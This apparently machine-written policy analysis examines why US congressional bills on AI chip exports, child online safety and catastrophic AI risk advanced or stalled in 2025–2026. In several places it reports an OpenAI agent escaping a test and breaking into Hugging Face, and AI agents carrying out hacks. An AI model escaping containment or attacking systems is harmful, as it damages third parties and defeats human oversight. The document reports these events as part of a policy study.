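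Banks's GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The Senate included it in its defense bill for fiscal 2026, which passed 77 to 20 in October 2025 (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). The vote is poor evidence of support for the chip provision, because senators were voting on the whole defense bill and the provision was in a package of amendments considered noncontroversial.

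The White House opposed the GAIN AI Act provision. In September, Sacks urged senators to remove it, according to the law firm Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). Administration officials argued that export limits would push foreign customers toward competitors and weaken America's position, investingLive (2025) reported. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objected that the act would also cover older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier restrictions.

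Companies on both sides of the act could say they were defending the American lead, and each side's view of that lead matched its business interests. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the act, while Microsoft supported it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reported that Amazon also supported it. Microsoft buys Nvidia's chips, and the act would have given both Microsoft and Amazon first claim on them.

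The House version of the defense bill had no such provision, and the negotiators left it out of the final text in December 2025. Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. That is about what Nvidia spent on all its federal lobbying in 2025, so unless he was counting other spending, Nvidia must have spent less than that on this bill.

### The chip bills of 2026

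In January 2026 a new rule let Chinese buyers apply for H200 chips, up to half the number sold in the United States. Khawam estimates that the rule could allow nearly 900,000 chips of that power, about twice what China's own factories are expected to make in 2026. That would be enough to train models as good as the best American ones.

On January 21 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would limit such sales. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast of Florida, had introduced it. Sacks replied "Correct" to a social media post that called the bill an attack on presidential authority.

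The committee also approved two related bills. By July all three were in a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027, according to Senator Jim Banks's office's *Tech* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes their terms as of December 4:

| Bill | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips |
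| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and gives allies 150 days to adopt similar controls |

Mills (2026) reported in September, in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, that the two companies had lobbied the administration to remove or soften these provisions. The bills became milder. The committee's version had banned Blackwell sales for two years, and negotiators relaxed the rules on servicing equipment. The committee's Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require tracking. It also accepted periodic inspections. Rehman (2026) criticizes this in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* because a smuggler who can predict an inspection can move the chips beforehand.

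In November a controversy over smuggled chips and the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, brought more Republicans to the cause. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described a veto-proof majority as possible. On December 3 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

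Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, endorsed the chip bills for the first time that day. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three. But the final text was still unpublished on December 4, and none of the bills had become law by December 6. The controversy cannot be the main reason the bills got so far, because they were already in the Senate package in July.

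### Did the argument change votes?

The chip bills are good evidence that concern about China was more than a cover for industry's interests. Members of both parties supported them despite opposition from Nvidia and Sacks. Banks justified his bill with the same premise Cruz had used, that the winner of the AI race would have military superiority (Senator Jim Banks's office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)).

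The argument was much less effective as a reason to remove rules. Obsolete reported that Cruz's committee called its fact sheet on the 2025 moratorium "Investing In AI and Beating China in the AI Race", but the Senate still removed the moratorium. Trump also warned that China would catch up, but Congress left an override of state laws out of that year's defense bill. Blocking a new safety law takes fewer people than removing existing rules, so the argument might still have helped the leaders who controlled the agenda, even without winning a majority.

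The administration's record is the hardest to reconcile with the argument. If a few weeks of testing could erase the US lead, selling China several hundred thousand powerful chips should look far more dangerous. Sacks's theory of leverage gives a reason to accept that danger, but the sales also brought revenue to Nvidia and the Treasury. Commercial interests probably had some influence on what the administration counted as helping China.

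Johnson's record is more consistent with sincere concern, since House leaders accepted the chip restrictions in 2026. But his September warning was about a moratorium on AI development, which the FRONTIER Act did not contain. The chip bills are weaker evidence about Cruz, because the Banking Committee handles export controls.

When Cruz blocked Warner's bill, he mentioned China, state laws and the new board's powers. At the time he was negotiating his own bill, which would reportedly give AI companies a duty of care, so he cannot have thought that every safety law would make the US lose the AI race to China. The China argument probably affected how strict a law he would accept, but without it he would still have had his other two objections.

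## Did child safety take the place of catastrophic risk?

Child-safety bills got much further than bills on catastrophic risk, but they took up little of Congress's limited committee and floor time, so competition for that time doesn't seem to explain the stall. On August 5, 2026, Ted Cruz's committee approved four technology bills, all about children. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill had been waiting in the same committee for ten months and was not on the agenda. As of December 6, only one of the main child-safety bills had become law.

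### Why children's bills had an advantage

Harms to children have identifiable victims, whose parents can travel to Washington. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reports that parents at the August 5 meeting held up placards with pictures of their dead children. Other parents had watched the Senate Judiciary Committee approve a chatbot bill in April. In July, a group called ParentsSOS wrote to Cruz and Maria Cantwell asking for a markup of the Kids Online Safety Act, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

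Supporters of the catastrophic-risk bills mostly had to warn about disasters that had not happened yet. The closest example of a victim that summer was Hugging Face, an AI software platform that an OpenAI agent broke into after escaping from a test. Watchdog groups asked Congress to investigate, but a company's security breach is unlikely to move senators as much as a parent who has lost a child.

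Hawley's arguments for his own bills reflect the difference. He introduced the testing bill and the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over harmful AI products, on consecutive days in September 2025. According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, he told parents that the AI LEAD Act would let them sue when AI harmed their children. He stressed American jobs when promoting the testing bill.

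### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The one major success was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on May 19, 2025. Cruz sponsored it in the Senate and María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, in the House. It makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of receiving notice, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The law covers both real and AI-generated images, and protects adults as well as children.

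The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent and the House by 409 to 2. Melania Trump publicly supported it, and its Senate sponsor chaired the committee that handled it. Its terms were also easy to accept because they require a platform to remove a particular image after a complaint. Members didn't have to agree on how dangerous future AI models might be, and the law doesn't regulate how companies develop them. A catastrophic-risk bill can't copy that approach, because removing a pathogen's design from a website does little good after someone has used it.

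The TAKE IT DOWN Act cannot have taken time away from the main catastrophic-risk bills. Trump signed it more than four months before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced theirs.

### Three bills on platforms and chatbots

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), by Blackburn and Blumenthal, would give online platforms a duty of care toward minors, covering harms from features such as endless scrolling. Platforms would also have to offer protective default settings, tools for parents and a way to report harm. An earlier version passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024 as part of a package but did not pass the House.

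This time the bill had 75 cosponsors, according to Legis1. Cruz's committee approved it by voice vote on August 5 (Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). David Inserra of the Cato Institute called it a "dangerous assault on free speech" because the government could decide which lawful content was harmful to minors.

Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act would ban AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, for anyone under 18. Chatbots would have to tell all users that they are not human. Companies could face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encouraged them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026). The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026.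 Civil liberties groups objected that its wording was too broad, The Record reported in *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

Cruz's CHATBOT Act, which he wrote with Brian Schatz, leaves more to parents. As introduced, it would require family accounts for children under 13 and a parent's consent for teenagers, the American Action Forum says. Parents could limit their children's time with a chatbot, control what it remembers and read the conversations. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the rules. The bill cleared the Senate Commerce Committee on August 5 with unanimous support, according to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

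So Cruz was willing to regulate AI companies to protect children. But his bill creates no new regulator and doesn't address how companies train their most powerful models, so supporting it is consistent with his objections to Warner's AI Safety Board.

### Blackburn's omnibus

Marsha Blackburn tried to put both subjects in one bill. On March 18, 2026, she released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Trump had asked her to "take a shot at drafting" a starting point for talks, she said in a hearing that day, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). The draft joined proposals from both parties:

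- **Children:** KOSA, Hawley's limits on companion chatbots, and a duty of care for chatbot developers.
- **Creators:** the NO FAKES Act, which restricts AI copies of a person's voice or likeness, and a rule that training AI on copyrighted works without permission is not fair use.
- **Platforms:** an end, after two years, to Section 230, the law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post.
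- **Advanced AI:** the Energy Department testing program from the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

In return, Blackburn offered Trump "one federal rulebook" in place of conflicting state laws (Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Before she released the text, the National Law Review expected her plan to override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

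At this point child safety was helping a catastrophic-risk bill. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program had little support of its own, but it could have become law as a small part of a popular package.

The package seems to have shrunk by June. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on June 8 that the White House was negotiating to support some of Blackburn's priorities in exchange for overriding some state AI laws. Her spokesperson listed the Senate version of KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification, but not the testing program, though the spokesperson may have named only the best-known parts. If the negotiators had dropped the program, the deal still covered child safety but no longer addressed catastrophic risk.

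Axios also concluded that the talks made the Obernolte-Trahan draft, published four days earlier, an unlikely vehicle for AI policy in this Congress. This is the strongest evidence that child safety displaced catastrophic risk, because the White House was bargaining over a package centered on children while a bipartisan proposal on frontier AI was available. But the White House may have been bargaining mainly to win the support of Blackburn, whose withdrawal had sunk the 2025 moratorium and whose backing Axios considered key to passing any override.

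The talks soon ran into trouble. White House officials disagreed over how many state laws a deal should override, and children's groups were uncomfortable with overriding any, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). On July 20, Trump met Cruz and Blackburn but did not give the package his final endorsement. *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) describes conflicting reports about Cruz. Politico's sources said he doubted the package could pass the Senate, while Punchbowl later reported that he would support it.

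Duball attributes some of the hesitation to the House, which had passed its own children's package and was working on the Obernolte-Trahan proposal. Trump and Cruz would have had to spend effort on a Senate bill that the House might reject. The draft's terms on copyright and Section 230 probably also made it harder to support, since they would have exposed AI companies and platforms to many more lawsuits. Cruz also had reason to be wary of Blackburn. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) says "bridges were burned" when she abandoned their deal in 2025.

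Cruz's committee approved KOSA as a separate bill two weeks after the White House meeting. Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, withdrew a modest amendment on advertising for mental health services after the committee's leaders asked for a bill without additions. A mandatory testing program for frontier models would have had no chance of being added.

### How much time did children's bills take?

The records of the two groups of bills are very different:

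| Subject | Bill | Furthest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Children and sexual images | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Became law, May 2025 |
| | DEFIANCE Act (lawsuits over sexual deepfakes) | Passed the Senate, January 2026 |
| | COPPA 2.0 (minors' data privacy) | Passed the Senate, March 2026 |
| | KIDS Act (House package) | Passed the House, June 2026 |
| | GUARD Act | Approved by Senate Judiciary, April 2026 |
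| | KOSA (Senate version) and CHATBOT Act | Approved by Senate Commerce, August 2026 |
| Catastrophic risk | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Referred to committee, September 2025 |
| | FRONTIER Act | Referred to committees, July 2026 |
| | AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced, July 2026 |

The children's bills took little floor time, however. The Senate passed COPPA 2.0 by unanimous consent, according to Particle.news' *Senate Unanimously Passes COPPA 2.0 as House Panel Advances Partisan KIDS Act*, and the House passed the KIDS Act under suspension of the rules, both of which are quick procedures. Skipping all these bills would have freed a few hours, far less than a contested catastrophic-risk bill could have needed in the Senate.

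Preparing the bills took much longer. A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on 19 children's bills around the start of December 2025, according to the *Monthly Policy Newsletter* (2025) of SIIA, a software industry association. In March the full committee approved the KIDS Act with no Democratic votes, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Brett Guthrie and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, then negotiated for three months before announcing a bipartisan version on June 22. The House passed it a week later.

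That was about seven months from the hearing to the floor, on a subject the House had argued over for years. At the same pace, the FRONTIER Act would not have reached the floor until February 2027, even if Guthrie had held a hearing on the day it was introduced. The KIDS Act did not directly block that bill, because the House had passed the KIDS package 24 days before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. Work on children's bills might have kept the committee's staff from studying frontier AI earlier in the year, but nobody involved has said so publicly.

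The Senate Commerce Committee's record fits displacement even less well. At the end of July 2025, the committee had not taken up KOSA, although Cruz said he remained committed to the bill, according to Axios' *Tech policy bills to watch after recess* (2025). The committee marked it up a year later. For the last ten months of that year, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill was waiting in the same committee. If Cruz had been setting testing aside to make time for child safety, KOSA, with its 75 cosponsors, would hardly have waited so long.

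Cruz's priorities, more than a lack of time, determined which bills the committee considered on August 5. He had told Politico in June that his planned markup was meant for "legislation that has a real chance of passing into law". The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill then had two cosponsors and no sign of White House support, so it would not have met that standard even if the agenda had been empty. The committee approved four bills by voice vote and took up a fifth, on age checks for pornography websites, which did not advance for lack of a quorum, as Liu reports. Cruz could have added the testing bill to the agenda as well.

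Displacement is easier to see in Hawley's work. He chairs the Judiciary Committee's panel on crime and counterterrorism. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the panel spent much of this Congress on harms to children online. Hawley set that agenda himself. The panel's subject would also have allowed hearings on terrorists using AI to build weapons, one of the dangers in his testing bill. Such hearings would have given the bill a public record and perhaps more cosponsors, though they could not have forced Cruz to schedule a markup.

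### Did child safety help the catastrophic-risk bills?

Child safety helped protect state laws on catastrophic risk. According to Axios, Blackburn turned against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws mainly because of Tennessee's AI laws, including its protections for musicians, and her long campaign for children's online safety. The fight was largely about those issues, but the Senate's removal of the moratorium also left states free to regulate catastrophic risk, and California, New York and Illinois all later enacted laws on frontier AI.

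Whether this helped the federal bills is less clear, because the state laws also gave Democrats something to lose in a deal. Blackburn also lost goodwill in the fight. Axios' sources expected it to make KOSA harder to pass in both chambers, and she needed Cruz's cooperation for the testing bill too.

Working on children's bills also built relationships between Republicans and Democrats. All three Senate sponsors of the testing bill had led major child-safety bills. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was pushing for a minimum age for social media (Roll Call, *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck*, 2026). These members had already accepted that technology companies needed binding rules, and had practice defending that view to their own parties.

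Yet little of that support carried over to the testing bill. Of the 22 senators who voted for the GUARD Act in April 2026, at least 19 had not cosponsored the testing bill by June. Many of KOSA's 75 cosponsors did not sign it either, though both were Blumenthal's bills. A senator can support parental controls on a chatbot without wanting the Energy Department to inspect its code.

### Did both kinds of bill meet the same obstacles?

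The children's bills ran into some of the same problems. The House removed the duty of care from its version of KOSA before passing the KIDS Act 267 to 117, 11 votes more than the two-thirds majority it needed. Guthrie called the text a "workable compromise" (Axios, *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety*, 2026). Blackburn and Blumenthal called it a "pale imitation" of accountability (Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, 2026). In October, the two chambers still had not agreed on a text.

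The dispute resembles the one over the Senate's draft on catastrophic risk, which also reportedly included a duty of care. In both cases Congress had to decide whether to impose a broad legal obligation on companies or a list of specific requirements. Industry lobbied against children's bills too. Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* reported that Hawley complained of a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" against the bill. The campaign did not win over any committee members.

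In other ways, the children's bills faced fewer obstacles. Outside Blackburn's omnibus, the dispute over state laws was much milder, because both versions of KOSA would let states keep making their own rules, according to CT Mirror. An analyst told The Daily Signal that KOSA and the GUARD Act might have enough support to pass both chambers if separated from the rest of the omnibus.

The White House was also willing to help, in exchange for concessions. Blackburn said it had signaled support for KOSA's duty of care. In July it arranged for Meta and Google to send lower-ranking executives instead of their chief executives to a Senate hearing on child safety. In return, the administration backed a bill on sextortion, or blackmail with sexual images, named after James Woods, a 17-year-old who killed himself after being blackmailed. His parents condemned the deal, Lau and colleagues report. There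 is no record of a comparable deal for a catastrophic-risk bill.

KOSA is therefore a useful guide to how a catastrophic-risk bill might have fared under much better conditions. It had a sympathetic White House, organized support from parents and more than enough cosponsors to end a filibuster. The House passed a weaker version, but KOSA still had not become law by December. With similar advantages, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would probably have got out of committee and might have passed the Senate, but the House could still have stopped it.

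Some child-safety measures had one more chance in the lame-duck session. As of November 17, the Senate's package of agreed changes to the defense bill included a proposal by Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, to let more victims of child sexual abuse sue online platforms. The DEFIANCE Act had passed the Senate in January, but ten months later the House still had not taken it up, and Paris Hilton was at the Capitol urging members to act.

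## Was the interest substantive or symbolic?

The six main sponsors of the catastrophic-risk bills mostly behaved like people who wanted a law. Most other members of Congress did little beyond making statements, at least until the fall of 2026. If most of the interest was symbolic, the bills would have lacked the votes to pass even with a friendlier committee chair or president.

### Position-taking

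The political scientist David Mayhew gave the standard account of symbolic behavior in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974). He assumed that members of Congress want above all to be reelected. To that end, they advertise to make their names known, claim credit for benefits that voters can trace to them, and take positions by publicly stating views that their voters or donors like. A member benefits from a position as soon as he or she states it. Whether a law follows matters much less, because voters seldom blame one of 535 members when a bill fails.

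A member who takes a position may be entirely sincere, so the useful question is what members did after they spoke.

Political scientists can only partly distinguish serious bills from symbolic ones. Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman, in *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Congress* (2014), score members by how far their bills advance, giving more weight to important bills. But a sponsor whose bill was blocked by a committee chair gets the same low score as one who never tried to advance it.

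Frances Lee argues in *Insecure Majorities* (2016) that parties competing closely for control of Congress write many bills to show voters how they differ, with little hope of passing them. Bipartisan bills are badly suited to that purpose, which is some evidence that interest in the bills on catastrophic risk was substantive. But such bills can still help an individual sponsor. Gregory Koger interviewed members and their staff for *Position Taking and Cosponsorship in the U.S. House* (2003) and found that cosponsoring shows leaders that a bill has support and shows voters where the member stands.

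### Testing the six sponsors

Actions that take up a member's time or lose them allies or votes are better evidence of substantive interest than statements are. The table rates the six lead sponsors on five tests. The ratings are rough judgments based on the public record up to early December 2026.

| Member | Cosponsors | Precise text | Attaching the proposal to other bills | Pressing for a vote | Opposing own party or president |
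|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley (R) | Weak | Mixed | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Blumenthal (D) | Weak | Mixed | Weak | Strong | Hardly tested |
| Obernolte (R) | Fair | Strong | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Trahan (D) | Fair | Strong | Weak | Fair | Fair |
| Lieu (D) | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong | Hardly tested |
| Moran (R) | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak | Fair |

None of the six bills attracted many cosponsors. Marsha Blackburn joined the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her position as a subcommittee chair on Senate Commerce might be enough to get the bill considered, though industry opposition could still stop it. Six months later, the committee had not acted. The FRONTIER Act started with six sponsors, including Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who both sit on House Energy and Commerce. Ted Lieu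 is vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus, but his AI Kill Switch Act had only one coauthor, Nathaniel Moran, when they announced it.

The bills do better on precision, since all three specify who must comply, what they must do and what happens if they refuse. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a powerful model and would fine them up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* in Tom's Hardware.

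Strict terms are ambiguous evidence of substantive interest, however, because a sponsor who expects a bill to fail can make it as tough as supporters like. The Senate text of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill shows some signs of this. It raises the possibility of nationalizing AI development but authorizes no money for the testing program, which would need to hire people with the skills of sophisticated attackers. A sponsor preparing for a markup would probably have addressed funding, although Congress could provide it later and leaving it out avoids an objection to the bill's cost.

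Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their proposed override of state laws between June and July, which is a more convincing sign that they wanted a law. A legislator who only wants to take a position has little reason to compromise, since each change risks annoying people who liked the original.

The evidence that the sponsors' interest was substantive is weakest on their use of must-pass bills. Hawley knew how to use the defense bill, because the Senate's package of agreed changes in November included his proposal with Dick Durbin on child sexual abuse. No reports mention a similar attempt for the testing program, the FRONTIER Act or the AI Kill Switch Act, though there may have been one, since members file hundreds of amendments that the press never covers. Leaders also reserve these packages for proposals that hardly anyone opposes, and Cruz would probably have objected to mandatory testing.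 But filing an amendment takes little effort, and even a rejected one would have put the leaders' refusal on record.

Obernolte's replacement text for the House Science Committee's AI security bill came closest to offering another route, but it left out the duties on companies that made the FRONTIER Act controversial.

Hawley, Blumenthal and Lieu pressed hardest for a vote. Lieu said in an August interview that Congress had to get the bill "across the finish line this year" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Solender reported that Lieu also privately urged Democratic leaders to create a select committee on AI if the party won the House. A private request is fairly good evidence of seriousness, because a member can't count on voters hearing about it. But there is no report that any of the four House sponsors started a discharge petition.

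A harder test for the three Republicans is whether they opposed their own side, and Hawley did so most clearly. At a hearing on September 30, 2026, he called for new AI regulations, including a law making companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), this stance put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

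Obernolte's bill would create a new federal regulator, which the White House had asked Congress not to do. Moran's bill would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a company to slow or shut down an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Both men could tell Trump that the new powers would belong to his cabinet, so their break with him was milder than Hawley's.

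Democrats risked nothing with their own voters by disagreeing with Trump. Trahan is the only one of the three who clearly took a risk with her own side, because she accepted overriding state laws, a move many Democrats disliked.

### Who acted before the warnings?

The dates of their bills are some of the best evidence that these six were serious. All of them had introduced a bill before September 2026, when the subject began to dominate the news. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced theirs almost a year before then, and neither faced reelection in 2026, so they had little immediate need for a new issue. Moran introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, about a month before the kill-switch bill, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

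The text of the U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) carries a drafting date of July 13, apparently before OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had attacked another company. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill ten days later, just after the disclosure. The incident may have affected when they announced the bill, but it probably wasn't why they wrote it.

### The warnings of September 2026

Attention to catastrophic risk rose suddenly in September 2026 for reasons outside Congress, so comparing the other members' behavior before and after is a natural test of whether their interest was substantive.

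Early that month, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes the reaction in Congress. The Hugging Face attack in July had already alarmed many members. On September 9, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation".

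Then the heads of the largest AI companies joined in. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities, and that Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed with him. Members of Congress could therefore no longer say that the whole industry opposed regulation.

The House was about to leave for six weeks, so the lack of a new law by the election is weak evidence about members' sincerity. A fairer test is whether they took steps that could be completed in a few days.

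Many responses required almost no commitment. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, already a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, announced a caucus on small AI businesses. Its goals included starting work on a federal framework, but a caucus is an informal group that cannot approve legislation. Senator Susan Collins of Maine, who was in a tight race, said the best approach would balance AI's promise with its risks, which committed her to no particular bill. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, went further and said the country had to slow AI development, but he had no vote in Congress.

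John Thune's response is harder to classify. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that on September 14, the day Trump called the danger a hoax, the majority leader said that guardrails on frontier models "make sense to me". Contradicting a president of his own party carried some political risk, and Thune was negotiating a bill. LaCasse reports that people close to those talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was the main motive. But Thune and Amy Klobuchar had been working on AI legislation since the previous Congress, so the resignation probably explains the new urgency better than it explains the effort itself. Thune never introduced the bill or gave floor time to anyone else's.

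Hawley and Blumenthal did more, demanding a vote on their bill in the letter that Solender obtained. They argued that hacking by groups of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger and that "Congress cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer".

Hawley also wrote to Altman that a Senate subcommittee would investigate the Hugging Face attack, and asked him to answer 16 questions by October 1. An investigation takes staff time and can produce evidence for a later bill. But Hawley's September 30 hearing came a year and a day after he introduced the testing bill, and he had spent much of his hearing time in between on children's safety. So even Hawley, the most committed Republican sponsor, gave catastrophic risk more of his time once it was in the news.

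On September 15, Roll Call reported that neither party had united behind a plan and that no bill seemed to have a critical mass of support. Some members still doubted that Congress needed to act.

Over the following months, the attention produced legislative proposals as well as statements. In October, Maria Cantwell published her own framework for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act followed in November and December. Hashim and colleagues concluded that vague calls for action on AI had become bill text within a few months.

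A letter to Senate leaders gives an outside standard for judging that text. On September 16 a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies set out the minimum it expected from a federal law. The letter, published by ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made three main demands:

- The government, not the companies, must set binding safety standards.
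- Independent evaluations of advanced models must be mandatory.
- States must stay free to set stricter rules.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill meets the demands on testing and state laws, but it leaves safety standards to a later Congress. The July FRONTIER Act requires outside evaluations but does not meet the demand on state laws. The SAFE AI Act draft, published about two and a half months after the letter, would meet all three demands. These groups favor strong regulation, so a bill can be serious without satisfying them. But the comparison suggests that the proposals were becoming more ambitious as their chances of passing before January fell.

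California enacted independent verification of frontier AI models while the FRONTIER Act, which proposes something similar, was still in committee in Congress, though the state's legislators faced fewer obstacles because Democrats control its government. By early September, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed the verification bill and another on a registry of AI auditors. The state has until January 2028 to designate the verifiers and until January 2029 to set up the registry, LaCasse reports.

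### What the House voted on instead

On September 16, during the alarm about AI safety, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act 417 to 3. *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026) called it House Republicans' signature bill on the costs of data centers. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, led the bill.

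The bill directs state regulators to consider rules that would make data centers pay for the extra power costs they cause. The regulators could still reject those rules, because current law does not let Congress force federal standards on states when they set electricity rates. *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs* (Gold, 2026) reported that members of both parties were eager for an achievement to campaign on. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) reported that Evans, Castor and many of the Republican cosponsors were in competitive races.

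Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, reported that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" an existing trend of states adopting special rates for very large power users. The analysts also thought it was unlikely to pass the Senate before the election. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described the bill as "relatively toothless".

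This bill is close to a textbook case of position-taking. It let 417 members go on record for a popular position, imposed no duty on any company and angered almost nobody. Symbolic bills like this are often the easiest to pass. The catastrophic-risk bills would have imposed large fines and created new regulators, so their failure to advance is not evidence that they were symbolic.

When Michael Gold of The New York Times asked House Republicans how they would respond to concerns about AI, some pointed to the electricity bill, which has nothing on safety. For those members, the bill served as a substitute for safety legislation in public debate. The vote on it did not directly displace a vote on AI safety, because the FRONTIER Act was not ready for the floor.

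### The small measures that advanced

Two measures closer to catastrophic risk got further than the main bills. Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Among other things, the committee must study how AI might develop into artificial general intelligence and how the military should adopt and govern such systems. Artificial general intelligence means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

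Congress thus legislated on the prospect of far more capable AI when the Hawley-Blumenthal bill had only two sponsors. But the committee covers the military's own planning and cannot make an AI company do anything. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, four weeks after the bills of the 119th Congress expire.

The defense act for fiscal 2027 offered another opportunity. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The best-known AI measures in the negotiations, the three chip-export bills, would not require a developer to test or audit a model. The final text had not been published as of December 4 and could still include a smaller provision on advanced AI.

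The second measure is the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, which the House passed on July 20, 2026. Companies that sell made-to-order synthetic DNA can screen each order for sequences from dangerous organisms. The bill directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to do measurement research and lead the development of standards that make this screening more reliable. Brian Babin told the House that the bill would help ensure the technology behind American biotechnology "cannot be turned against us", according to the Congressional Record (2026).

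Screening addresses one of the main fears about AI, that a chatbot could help someone design a pathogen. That person would still need the physical DNA, and a seller that checked its orders well could stop them from getting it, whichever model they used. But the standards would come from consensus among those involved, and such standards are normally voluntary, so a seller could legally ignore them unless Congress or a federal agency made screening compulsory.

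The House passed the biosecurity bill by voice vote, which gave members no individual vote to advertise, so position-taking is an unlikely motive for most of them. The bill also came before the September warnings, so nobody wrote it to calm public alarm.

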